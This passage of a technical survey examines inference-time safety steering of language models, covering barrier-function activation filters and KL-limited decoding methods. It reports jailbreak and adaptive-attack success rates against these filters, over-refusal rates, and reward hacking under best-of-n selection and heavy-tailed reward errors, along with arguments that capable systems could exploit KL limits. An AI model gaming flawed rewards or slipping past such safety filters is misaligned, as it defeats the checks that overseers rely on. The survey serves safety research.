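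The filter keeps each change small but intervenes often. It added a push at an average of 13.5 of the 16 layers per question, although Jana and colleagues describe it as selective. It solves a separate program at each layer, starting from a state that earlier pushes have already altered, so making the smallest push at each layer need not produce the smallest overall change. The choice of layers mattered more than the size of the pushes. Making every push 50 per cent longer reduced accuracy on the hard questions to 82.4 per cent, while starting at the first layer instead of layer 12 reduced it to 64.9 per cent.

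Pushing a hidden state can also affect later tokens, because the model stores information from each hidden state and uses it to process them. In a separate test, pushing the whole hidden state cut the share of captions with invented objects by 7.8 percentage points. Changing only the part used to look up information for the current token, which isn't stored for later tokens, cut it by 1.8 points. Jana and colleagues attribute the difference to the stored information, though a push to the whole state also carries forward into the layers above.

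The attention score is limited because it measures how much the model attends to the picture but not where. In one caption, BRACS did not correct the model's claim that a computer mouse was to the right of the keyboard, when it was on the left.

### Learning the constraint from labelled text

For most goals, such as avoiding harmful advice, nobody can read a suitable score directly from the model. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) introduces SaP (Safety Polytope), a method that learns a score from texts labelled safe or unsafe. SaP converts the hidden state into features and trains linear constraints on them. A state counts as safe only if it satisfies every constraint, so the safe region is a polytope, a shape with flat faces in many dimensions.

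To steer, SaP looks for the closest state inside the polytope, measuring distance by the sum of absolute changes. The features are not a linear function of the hidden state, so the one-line formula does not apply. SaP instead takes gradient steps that trade distance against constraint violations. This solves a soft version of the problem, so the result may still lie outside the safe region.

The learned constraints classified 91.2 per cent of test examples correctly on Llama2-7B, 90.8 per cent on Ministral-8B and 84.0 per cent on Qwen2-1.5B. An ordinary neural network of the same size did better on all three, with 97.3, 92.9 and 87.6 per cent, so the flat faces seem to reduce accuracy somewhat.

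Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, studied how many constraints are needed when each of 14 kinds of harm has its own set. They used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each hidden state with a few active features. On Qwen3.5-9B, two constraints worked best for 12 of the 14 categories, with accuracies of about 95 to 99 per cent. The older and much smaller Qwen2-1.5B was less consistent, with 94 per cent accuracy for drugs but only 69 per cent for misinformation. The study tested detection, not steering, but a filter built on the smaller model's misinformation classifier would often steer acceptable text and miss unacceptable text.

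### The barrier condition

SaP and BRACS constrain the score at a single moment. Control engineers usually constrain how it changes over time as well. The standard barrier condition is

rate of change of s ≥ −α · s,

where α is a positive number. Over one short step, this means that the new score must be at least (1 − α) times the old one. With α = 0.1, a score of 10 may fall to 9 and then to 8.1, so the state has to slow down as it approaches the boundary. A score of −5 must rise to at least −4.5, which removes a tenth of the violation. A larger α therefore allows faster movement inside the safe region but demands faster recovery outside it.

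BarrierSteer, which Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, introduced, treats each new token as one time step. Let hₜ be the current hidden state and hₜ₋₁ the previous token's. Without steering, the state changes by hₜ − hₜ₋₁. The program finds the closest change that meets the barrier condition:

minimise ‖u − (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)‖² subject to g·u + α · s(hₜ) ≥ 0.

Here u is the whole change from the previous state, so the corrected state is hₜ₋₁ + u, and g is the gradient of the score at hₜ. With one constraint, the solution has the same form as before but a different shortfall. BarrierSteer intervenes only when a score is negative, so it does not slow down states approaching the boundary from the safe side.

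For a linear score, the corrected score must be at least the previous token's score plus α times the current shortfall. If α = 0.1, the previous token scored 2 and the current one scores −5, the corrected score must be at least 2.5, well past the boundary at 0. If the previous token scored −4 instead, the corrected score only has to reach −3.5, which is still unacceptable. BarrierSteer's correction is therefore not the smallest push that makes the current state acceptable. It also doesn't shrink to zero as α approaches zero, because it must still reverse the whole drop in score since the previous token.

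Several constraints normally require a general solver, which is slow when the hidden state has thousands of coordinates. By default, BarrierSteer merges them into a single score:

S = −(1/κ) · ln( Σₖ exp(−κ · sₖ) ).

S is a smooth approximation to the lowest individual score. For scores of 2 and 3, S is 1.69 with κ = 1 and just under 2 with κ = 10. Since S is never higher than the lowest score, keeping S at or above zero satisfies every constraint. But S can be negative even when every constraint is satisfied. With κ = 0.01 and 14 scores that all equal 1, it is −263.

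### How well BarrierSteer works

Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and attacks designed to make models comply with them. They used 320 harmful behaviours for training and kept another 80 for testing. An automatic classifier labelled each model response as safe or unsafe, and every token in the response received that label, so the opening words of a harmful answer count as unsafe even if they are just "Sure, here is".

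Tran and colleagues justify this by arguing that a hidden state contains information about the request and all the text so far, not only the current word. This approach gave them about 2.75 million labelled states per model, though these came from only a few hundred behaviours and are far from independent. They then trained four barriers, each a five-layer neural network. Training penalises the networks when any of a safe state's four scores is negative, or when none of an unsafe state's scores is clearly negative.

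The table gives percentages before and after steering. The figure for ordinary attacks is an average over nine methods. The adaptive attack searches for prompts that work against the steered model itself. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that the model declines. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Model | Ordinary attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
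|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70.0 → 53.0 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74.0 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72.0 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62.0 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all the ordinary attacks, whereas SaP let 5 to 24 per cent succeed. Part of the benefit comes from calculating a new correction for each state. When Tran and colleagues used the barriers on Gemma only to decide when to add a fixed vector, 18.2 per cent of ordinary attacks still succeeded.

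The adaptive results vary much more. On Gemma, the attack succeeded at least 53 per cent of the time at every strength tested. Removing a fixed direction from the hidden state lowered the success rate to 32 per cent but also cut Gemma's GSM8K score from 74 to 50.

BarrierSteer is fast because it avoids SaP's repeated gradient steps. On Qwen2-1.5B, each correction took 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 for SaP. The relative difference in total generation time was smaller because that time also includes running the model. A batch of responses took 35 seconds without steering, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

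### Choosing the strength

The parameter α sets how strongly BarrierSteer corrects a violation. Tran and colleagues tested seven values on each model, and these are some of the results for Qwen2-1.5B, again in per cent:

| α | Ordinary attacks | Adaptive attacks | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.9 | 62.0 | 27.6 | 55.7 | 24.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 28.0 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
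| 0.01 | 0.7 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 50.2 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 76.9 | 37.8 | 7.3 |

Even the weakest setting stops nearly all ordinary attacks, which fits the calculation that the correction stays substantial when α is close to zero. Stronger settings mainly help against the adaptive attack, but increasing α from 0.01 to 1 also raises over-refusal from 29 to 77 per cent and lowers MMLU from 56 to 38.

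The right strength differs between models. *Barrier Steering* gives α = 0.01 as the setting for its main comparison, but the figures there for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match those for α = 0.1 in its appendix. On Ministral, 0.1 works well, but doubling it to 0.2 raises over-refusal from 21 to 68 per cent and cuts the GSM8K score from 63 to 10.

Qwen2-1.5B's GSM8K score falls from 24.9 to 13.0 at the weakest setting and hardly changes over the next hundredfold increase in α. Tran and colleagues nevertheless write that their method maintains GSM8K performance. The drop needs an explanation, but they don't give one in the paper or discuss the drop in the appendix.

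Three quite different methods (adding a fixed vector, removing a fixed direction and SaP) also scored between 12.4 and 13.1 on this model. These similar scores suggest a common cause, perhaps in the software that intercepts the hidden states, rather than damage from the pushes. But a fourth method that edits the same layer scored 22.9, so the cause remains unclear. Running the same software with every push set to zero would help show whether the software is responsible.

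MMLU and GSM8K consist of harmless questions, on which a good filter should rarely act, so they test whether the filter interferes with ordinary use. They don't test whether the text is still good after the filter corrects a hidden state. The attack results don't test this either, because a garbled answer counts as a successful defence. Tran and colleagues report no KL divergence or other measure of how much the filter changes the output.

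Their experiment on merging constraints has a similar gap. They trained one barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm and applied them to Qwen2-1.5B, whose unsteered responses were harmful 22.8 per cent of the time. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7 per cent on average, and the merged score to 0.9 per cent. The merged score used κ = 0.01, at which S can be hundreds of points below zero even when every barrier is satisfied, so it probably required very large pushes.

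With κ between 2 and 50, where S is much closer to the lowest individual score, the harmful rate was 7.6 to 9.0 per cent, higher than the average for a single barrier. Solving the program with all 14 constraints unmerged gave 1.8 per cent, so the barriers can work together. But the experiment didn't measure over-refusal or competence, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from heavy steering.

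### Controlling only the first token

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) proposes adding one extra token at the start of the prompt and steering its hidden state as it passes through the layers, instead of steering the current token. Later tokens can attend to the extra token, so the steering eventually affects the last token, which determines what the model writes next. The survey by Rodríguez Abella and colleagues presents this method alongside a filter from Keio University that acts on candidate tokens instead of hidden states.

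Silvestre and colleagues treat the layers as a continuous process in which depth plays the role of time. Pushing the first token does not immediately change how fast the last token's score is rising or falling. It changes how that speed itself will change, much as a car's accelerator affects its speed before its position. They therefore use the barrier condition twice. They define a second score,

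s₁ = (rate of change of s) + α · s,

and require that s₁ also meets a barrier condition. If s and s₁ both start at zero or above, neither can become negative.

Their main theorem is that this works with almost any toxicity score and almost any attention weights. The score must be smooth, and its gradient must not vanish on or outside the boundary of the safe region, since otherwise no small change would improve the score. "Almost any" means that the exceptions have zero volume. A particular trained model could still be an exception, so someone would have to check its weights.

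Silvestre and colleagues ran no experiments and left the design of the controller to others. They argue that controlling a single token keeps the change to the model small. However, a large change to that token could still alter the whole output, since every later token can attend to it.

### The trouble with stopping at the boundary

In the worked example, the corrected state had a score of exactly zero. Whenever the closest-state program has to change a state, its exact solution lies on the boundary, because going any further would make the change larger than necessary. But a learned classifier is least reliable at the boundary.

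Suppose the learned score differs from the true one by a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of the states that the filter moves to a learned score of 0 are still unacceptable. If we require a learned score of 2, only about 2.3 per cent of the states it moves there are unacceptable, but the push in the worked example lengthens from 1 to 1.4.

Real errors may be worse because the push is not random. Finding the smallest change that reverses a classifier's decision is also a standard way to construct an adversarial example, an input altered just enough to be misclassified. A filter could therefore raise the score without changing what the model writes. A margin protects against ordinary errors near the boundary but helps much less against adversarial ones.

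BarrierSteer can overshoot the boundary, as the earlier calculation showed. However, it leaves a state unchanged if its scores are even slightly above zero, and its training does not require any margin between safe examples and the boundary.

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a required margin to first-token control. They use a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit as the score s approaches the margin ε:

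V(s) = ln( s / (s − ε) ).

With a margin of 0.1, V rises from 0.41 at a score of 0.3 to 0.69 at 0.2 and 2.40 at 0.11. The filter requires V to shrink towards its value at a chosen target score, so a state whose score drops below the target must move back towards it. Of the pushes that meet this requirement, the filter selects the one closest to a default push, using the same kind of one-line formula as before.

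They tested the filter on a toy transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle, and a single attention head. The score could not exceed 0.5, the margin was 0.1 and the target was 0.3. The default was no push. The first two rows and the last row of the table come from 150 trials without disturbances. The other rows come from 40 trials each, in which an adversary disturbed the push.

| | Ordinary barrier filter | Margin filter |
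|---|---|---|
| Median of the lowest score in each trial | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Trials that crossed the boundary | 0% | 0% |
| Crossed it under a disturbance of 0.1 | 55% | 18% |
| Crossed it under a disturbance of 0.2 | 78% | 65% |
| Average size of the push (root mean square) | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The margin filter stayed much further from the boundary, but its pushes were 56 times as large. In 1.3 per cent of the undisturbed trials, the score still fell below the margin, although the theory rules this out. The theory assumes that the filter updates continuously, whereas the simulation updated it at intervals. Singh and colleagues consider this difference a plausible cause but did not repeat the test with shorter intervals.

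They also did not compare the filter with a simpler alternative, an ordinary barrier filter with its threshold raised to 0.1 or 0.3. That would also keep the state away from the original boundary, perhaps with much smaller pushes. The experiment shows that a margin can help in a toy model, but not that enforcing it this way justifies the size of the pushes.

### What the guarantees cover

The theorems about first-token control concern an idealised transformer. Singh and colleagues list its omissions, including separate layers, finite numerical precision and the random sampling of tokens. The theorems allow a push of any size, and it has to be very large wherever the first token has little influence on the score. The guarantee no longer holds if the state enters a region where the first token has no influence on the score.

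The guarantee also applies to a smooth score, which many classifiers do not provide. Singh and colleagues suggest running the filter on a smooth approximation. If the approximation is always within 0.04 of the original classifier's score, a margin of 0.1 on the approximation ensures a margin of at least 0.06 on the original. But nobody has a similar bound on the difference between a classifier's score and a reader's judgement of the text.

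BarrierSteer runs on real models, but its guarantee covers only the learned scores and holds only as far as a simple local approximation describes how the hidden state changes. Tran and colleagues note that one correction may leave the state outside the safe region, and that even when the corrected state looks safe, the remaining layers and the choice of token can still produce unsafe text.

The guarantee in first-token control also may not carry over from one token to the next. It covers a state's path through the layers and holds only if the state meets the starting conditions at the first layer. After the model writes a token, the process restarts with a longer prefix, and the theorems don't ensure that the new starting state meets those conditions.

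## Trading reward against KL divergence

A small push to a hidden state can still change the text a lot. Another family of methods limits the change in the output probabilities directly. These methods start from the soft form of the least-change problem, with KL divergence as the measure of deviation:

maximise (average of R under Q) − λ · KL(Q||P).

### The best possible distribution

If Q can be any distribution, this problem has an exact solution. A reward R(y) equals λ times the logarithm of exp(R(y)/λ), so we can move it inside the logarithm of the KL term. The objective becomes

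−λ · Σ Q(y) · ln( Q(y) / (P(y) · exp(R(y)/λ)) ).

The terms P(y) · exp(R(y)/λ) do not add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution:

Q*(y) = P(y) · exp(R(y)/λ) / Z.

The objective equals λ · ln Z − λ · KL(Q||Q*). The first term does not depend on Q, and the second term is zero when Q equals Q* and negative otherwise, so the tilted distribution Q* is the only solution.

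Suppose three outputs have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With λ = 1, the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739, which add up to 2.154. Dividing by this sum gives the tilted probabilities, 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The average reward rises from 0.50 to 1.06, and the KL divergence from the reference distribution is 0.30 nats.

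| Penalty weight λ | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

As steering gets stronger, each further increase in reward requires more KL divergence. The first 0.07 nats of divergence raise the average reward by 0.26, while the last 1.24 nats raise it by only 0.41. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use Pinsker's inequality to show that if all rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, the average can rise by at most that maximum times √(KL/2). With λ = 1 in the example, this limit is 0.77 and the actual gain is 0.56.

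Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a belief update in which the reference model is the prior and the factor exp(R(y)/λ) serves as the evidence.

Some people set a KL budget instead of a penalty weight. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) uses this version, which maximises average reward while keeping KL within the budget. The solution is the same tilted distribution, with λ chosen so that it uses the whole budget. In the example, a budget of 0.30 nats gives λ = 1 again. No other distribution within 0.30 nats has a higher reward, because one that did would also score higher on the penalised objective, which the tilted distribution already maximises.

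A KL budget is often easier to interpret than a penalty, because a nat means the same thing for every reward model. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, so a λ that suits one reward model may be far too weak or too strong for another. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes how developers who train with a penalty often adjust λ during training to keep the KL near a target.

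### Training towards the tilted distribution

Sampling from Q* is impractical for real text. To choose one token correctly, we would need the average of exp(R/λ) over every way the reference model might finish the answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible continuations just ten tokens long. All practical methods therefore approximate Q*.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trades reward against KL divergence by changing the model's weights. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training then adjusts the language model to maximise the predicted reward minus the KL penalty. As Korbak and colleagues point out, this objective equals a constant minus λ · KL(Q||Q*), so training moves the model's distribution Q towards the tilted distribution Q*. The trained model takes no longer to run than the original,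 but changing λ requires retraining.

### Estimating the reward of unfinished answers

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The method trains a separate prefix scorer to estimate V, the average reward an unfinished answer would get if the reference model completed it. At each step, it multiplies each candidate token's reference probability by exp(V/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

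The scorer can learn from complete answers by the reference model, with the final reward as the target at every earlier position. This target is noisy because one answer may turn out well or badly by chance. Mudgal and colleagues instead propose using the scorer's own estimate one token later, averaged over the reference model's next-token probabilities, and using the real reward only at the end of an answer.

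Neither version samples exactly from the sequence-level tilted distribution, because the scorer averages the rewards before taking the exponential. Suppose tokens A and B are equally likely. After A, the reward is always 1. After B, it is 0 or 2 with equal probability. V is 1 in both cases, so Controlled Decoding keeps the tokens equally likely. With λ = 1, the exact weights are e ≈ 2.72 for A and (1 + e²)/2 ≈ 4.19 for B, so B should have a probability of about 0.61. B is more promising because later steering can favour the continuation with a reward of 2.

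The scorer can also select among short blocks of text. The program samples several continuations of, say, 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest estimated reward, and repeats this until the answer ends. In a test that rewarded longer answers, choosing among 6 blocks at a time gave about the same length and KL as choosing among 50 complete answers. Selecting by block also lets the user see the first block before the model finishes the answer.

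Results were weaker for helpfulness and harmlessness than for length, which is an easy target. Token-by-token control barely improved on the other methods. Selecting blocks helped substantially, though less than selecting complete answers, and smaller blocks generally gave worse results. One likely reason is the scorer's quality: it matched human preferences on 63 per cent of test pairs, compared with 71 per cent for the reward model it learned from.

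However, a scorer is easy to reuse. Mudgal and colleagues applied theirs to larger models without retraining it, and it still performed about as well as best-of-n. They could also combine rewards during generation. Steering towards helpfulness made answers longer, and adding a length penalty removed the extra length but also some of the gain in helpfulness.

### A KL budget for every token

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses a KL budget to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted books. It runs a risky model, which writes well but may have memorised protected text, alongside a weaker safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, it finds the next-token distribution closest to the risky model's while keeping the KL divergence from the safe model's within the budget.

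The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities:

Q(y) = P_safe(y)ʷ · P_risky(y)¹⁻ʷ / Z.

This is another tilted distribution, with the safe model in place of P. The reward for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the risky model's probability to the safe model's. The program chooses the smallest w between 0 and 1 that keeps the KL within the budget, so it leaves the risky model's probabilities unchanged wherever the two models roughly agree.

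Suppose that the risky model has memorised a sentence and gives its next word a probability of 0.99, while the safe model gives it 0.01. Using the risky model's probabilities would mean a KL divergence of 4.5 nats from the safe model. If the divergence is limited to 0.5 nats per word, the word's probability falls to about 0.22. Twenty such words in a row would then have a probability of less than one in a trillion.

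A fixed allowance per token would go mostly unused on the many tokens where the models agree, so He and colleagues carry the unused part forward to later tokens. If the allowance is 0.5 nats per token and each of the first ten tokens uses 0.1, then 4.5 nats are available for the eleventh. This is almost enough for the memorised word to pass unchanged, but the next memorised word would then have only about 0.5 nats available.

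The method also starts with a debt if the prompt itself looks memorised. To set the debt, it divides the risky model's probability for each token of the prompt by the safe model's, then averages the logarithms of the five largest ratios. With a debt of 3 nats, the first six tokens would come entirely from the safe model. He et al. found that copying usually begins early in the answer, and that removing either the debt or the saving made the results worse.

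Anchored Decoding was tested on passages from 16 copyrighted novels, with Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and a model with 1.8 billion parameters as the safe one. Six measures of copying were averaged and scaled so that the risky model's level counts as a reduction of 0 per cent and the safe model's as 100 per cent. Among settings that achieved a reduction of at least 75 per cent, Anchored Decoding reached a fluency of 4.02 out of 5, and 53 per cent of the factual claims in its biographies were supported. The best alternative, which takes the probabilities of common words from the safe model, reached 3.77 and 44 per cent. The safe model alone reached 3.0 and 9 per cent. Generation with Anchored Decoding was only about 1.1 times slower than with Llama alone, because the safe model is small.

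The formal guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. He and colleagues tested budgets from 0.1 to 20 nats per token over 200 tokens, or 20 to 4,000 nats in total. Suppose the safe model assigns a particular 200-token passage a probability of e⁻⁶⁰⁰, or 3 nats per token. Raising the probability of that passage to q uses roughly 600q nats. A total budget of 20 nats therefore limits the probability of copying it to about 3 per cent, 200 nats limits it to about 33 per cent, and 600 nats sets no limit. The guarantee also depends on the safe model's training data being free of protected text, and He and colleagues stress that it has no legal force.

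### Best-of-n as a cheap approximation

Best-of-n needs no training, no scorer for unfinished answers and no access to the model's probabilities. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, suppose we draw three samples and return the best one. The probability that all three have a reward of 0 is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the probability that none has a reward of 2 is 0.9³ = 0.729. Best-of-3 therefore returns rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 0.216, 0.513 and 0.271. Its average reward is 1.055 with a KL divergence of 0.32 nats, which is slightly worse than the tilted distribution with λ = 1, whose average reward is 1.064 with a divergence of 0.30 nats.

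For long answers, there is a simple formula for the KL. Rank all possible answers by reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If each answer is very rare, the rank u of a random answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best of n answers has density n · uⁿ⁻¹. The KL is the average logarithm of this density. Since the average of ln u for the best answer is −1/n, the result is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

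This gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 4.55 nats for n = 256. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, the model gives one of two equally likely answers, and only one of them earns a reward. Even a model that always gives the rewarded answer has a KL of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the KL cannot exceed that however large n is.

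The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16, the error is below 0.01 nats if no answer has a probability above about 1 in 50,000. Essays easily meet this condition, unlike yes-or-no answers.

Best-of-n can come very close to the tilted distribution. Balasundaram and Rameshwar proved that the two are identical only if the chance of an answer's reward falling at least x below the maximum shrinks exponentially with x. They also found that when each token depends on a limited context and the total reward is a sum of local rewards, the difference per token disappears as the text gets longer, though the total difference may still grow. However, n has to grow exponentially with length. For a budget of 0.05 nats per token and 200 tokens, their rule requires about 22,000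 samples.

In practice, best-of-n often does better than training. In the length experiment, Mudgal and colleagues found that it achieved more reward at the same KL than a standard reinforcement-learning method with a KL penalty. Its main drawback is computing time, because the model has to write n answers for every one the user sees.

### What "minimally invasive" means

Best-of-256 has a sequence-level KL of at most 4.55 nats. Entesari and colleagues measured a KL of 47.5 nats for MISVO, but they used prefixes from the reference model, so MISVO's sequence-level KL could be higher or lower. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that MISVO changes the output ten times as much as best-of-256.

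However, the comparison is not evidence that MISVO changes the output less than best-of-n does. "Minimally invasive" only describes how MISVO chooses among possible pushes. To show that it changes the output least, one would have to compare both methods' rewards at the same sequence-level KL.

Steering can also reach answers that selection almost never finds. Best-of-n would need about 10²¹ samples before the upper bound on its KL divergence reached 47.5 nats. Best-of-n is a simple way to find good answers, with a known limit on deviation, if the reference model writes one in every few dozen attempts. Finding much rarer answers requires steering or training the model and accepting a larger change.

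### When selection exploits a flawed reward

Beirami and colleagues regard a small KL divergence as a sign that a steered model keeps most of the reference model's abilities. A small KL is also supposed to limit the damage from errors in the reward model.

A flawed reward model can cause problems even at a low KL. Best-of-n selects the answer with the highest score, and some scores are high because the reward model has overestimated the answer. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that one of them is such an answer. Suppose that a reward model ranks answers correctly except that its top 5 per cent are worthless. Let the true value of every other answer equal its rank on a scale from 0 to 1. A random answer is then worth 0.45 on average. Best-of-4 raises this to 0.62, but best-of-16 lowers it to 0.39, because at least one of the 16 answers is in the worthless group 56 per cent of the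 time. Best-of-16 is therefore worse than picking an answer at random, although its KL is below 2 nats.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that as n grows, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. To test this, they generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversed the relationship between the measured and true rewards among the highest-scoring answers. The true reward rose and then fell as n increased. They saw the same pattern in a more realistic test, where small reward models learned from noisy comparisons and a larger reward model's scores served as the true reward.

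Their remedy, soft best-of-n, selects less aggressively. It draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(R/λ). A high λ makes the answers almost equally likely to be picked, and a λ near zero makes the method almost identical to ordinary best-of-n. When only the top 5 per cent of answers had misleading scores, a well-chosen λ gave about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-n from around n = 50, where the KL of best-of-n is still below 3 nats. Aminian and colleagues also found that this kind of smoothing helps, especially when the reward model is poor.

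Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random around a chosen average. If the rewards are evenly spread between 0 and 1, its KL is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average reward. It therefore approximates the tilted distribution well, but that distribution can itself exploit a flawed reward, so the user still has to choose the right strength. The same paper's HedgeTune algorithm looks for the point at which stronger selection stops raising the true reward. If the reward model is wrong throughout, that point is no steering at all. HedgeTune needs trustworthy scores for a sample of answers, perhaps from human judges or a more expensive model.

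### Rare answers with enormous rewards

Kwa and colleagues showed that a policy can exploit reward errors at a KL divergence close to zero if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls slowly as they get larger. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. We can add about 10 to the average reward by moving a probability of 10/t onto answers with rewards above t. With t = 1,000, this affects 1 per cent of answers and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it affects one answer in 100,000 and the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats.

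In a light-tailed distribution, extreme rewards are too rare for this to work. If the chance of a reward above t is e⁻ᵗ, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats for any large t.

Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed case "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. The name is a little misleading, because the steered model need not do anything disastrous. Its measured reward rises sharply, but nearly all its answers stay the same, so its true usefulness barely changes. The model becomes dangerous only if the few altered answers are very harmful.

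Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of it. Reassuringly, the two open reward models they examined mostly looked light-tailed, although one gave ambiguous results on random strings of tokens. They also searched for inputs that one of the models would wrongly score highly. Using the best input 1 per cent of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

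Developers can also cap the reward, but a cap does not remove ordinary errors, as the example with the worthless top 5 per cent shows. Kwa and colleagues think real errors are probably not independent of the true reward. They conclude that KL penalties alone cannot explain why training from human feedback works as well as it does.

### When the reference model allows bad outputs

A KL limit does little to prevent behavior that the reference model already shows fairly often. If the reference model does something with probability p, a model can do it every time with a KL divergence of only −ln p nats. A limit of 4.55 nats, the upper bound for best-of-256, therefore lets a model always do something that the reference model does only once in about 95 answers.

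Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this is a serious problem for advanced systems. Developers usually keep a model close to a base model that predicts human text, hoping it will avoid what a trustworthy person would avoid. But a base model trained on limited examples makes uncertain predictions about what a person would do in a new situation, so it must give some probability to actions that the person would never take. A capable system could choose those actions with only a modest increase in KL divergence.

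Cohen and colleagues prove that a KL constraint becomes unreliable when the base model is an ideal predictor of this kind. In 2024, they thought existing systems were too weak to show exactly this failure, but their experiment with a fine-tuned language model gave some evidence that the theory applies in practice. They suggest replacing the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do", which would rule out actions that a trusted person might not take.

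People who rely on KL limits can reply that each of these failures requires strong selection on a flawed reward, heavy-tailed errors or a reference model that cannot be trusted. This is a fair defence of mild steering towards a well-tested reward, but it is less convincing when nobody has checked the highest-scoring answers or knows how often the reference model does something dangerous.

### Limiting the largest increase

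For rare but serious harms, it is better to limit how much any output's probability can grow. Best-of-n does this automatically. If a harmful kind of answer has probability p, the chance that it appears among n samples is at most np, so best-of-n returns it with at most that probability.

A quantilizer gives the same kind of guarantee. It ranks the reference model's outputs by reward and samples at random from the top fraction, such as the top sixteenth. In that case, no output becomes more than 16 times as likely as it was under the reference model. If harm is never negative, the average harm is therefore at most 16 times that of the reference model, even if the reward is completely wrong.

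A KL limit is much weaker in this respect. The table shows what could happen to an answer that the reference model gives once in a million attempts:

| Method | KL (nats) | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any distribution with a KL of 1 nat | 1.00 | 9.5 in 100 |
| Best-of-16 | at most 1.84 | 16 in 1,000,000 |
| Quantilizer, top sixteenth | 2.77 | 16 in 1,000,000 |

The quantilizer has the highest KL in the table, yet it protects against this answer thousands of times better than the 1-nat limit does. Two methods with similar KL can also differ in how much they can raise the probability of a single output. For an answer of three blocks, choosing among 6 candidates for each block can make an output 6³ = 216 times as likely, while best-of-50 can make it at most 50 times as likely.

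He and colleagues tested a version of Anchored Decoding that limits the largest increase instead of the KL. This version gave a better balance between fluency and copying than the KL version, but a worse balance between factual accuracy and copying.

The chi-squared divergence is a compromise between the two kinds of limit. It equals the average of Q(y)/P(y) under Q, minus 1, so it grows much faster than KL when a rare output becomes common. Raising the one-in-a-million answer to 9.5 per cent gives a chi-squared divergence of about 9,000, while best-of-16 gives at most 15. In the heavy-tailed example, KL falls from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats as the manipulation becomes more extreme, but the chi-squared divergence rises from 100,000 to 100 million. Aminian and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed a chi-squared penalty after proving that best-of-n over-optimises a flawed reward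 when n is large.

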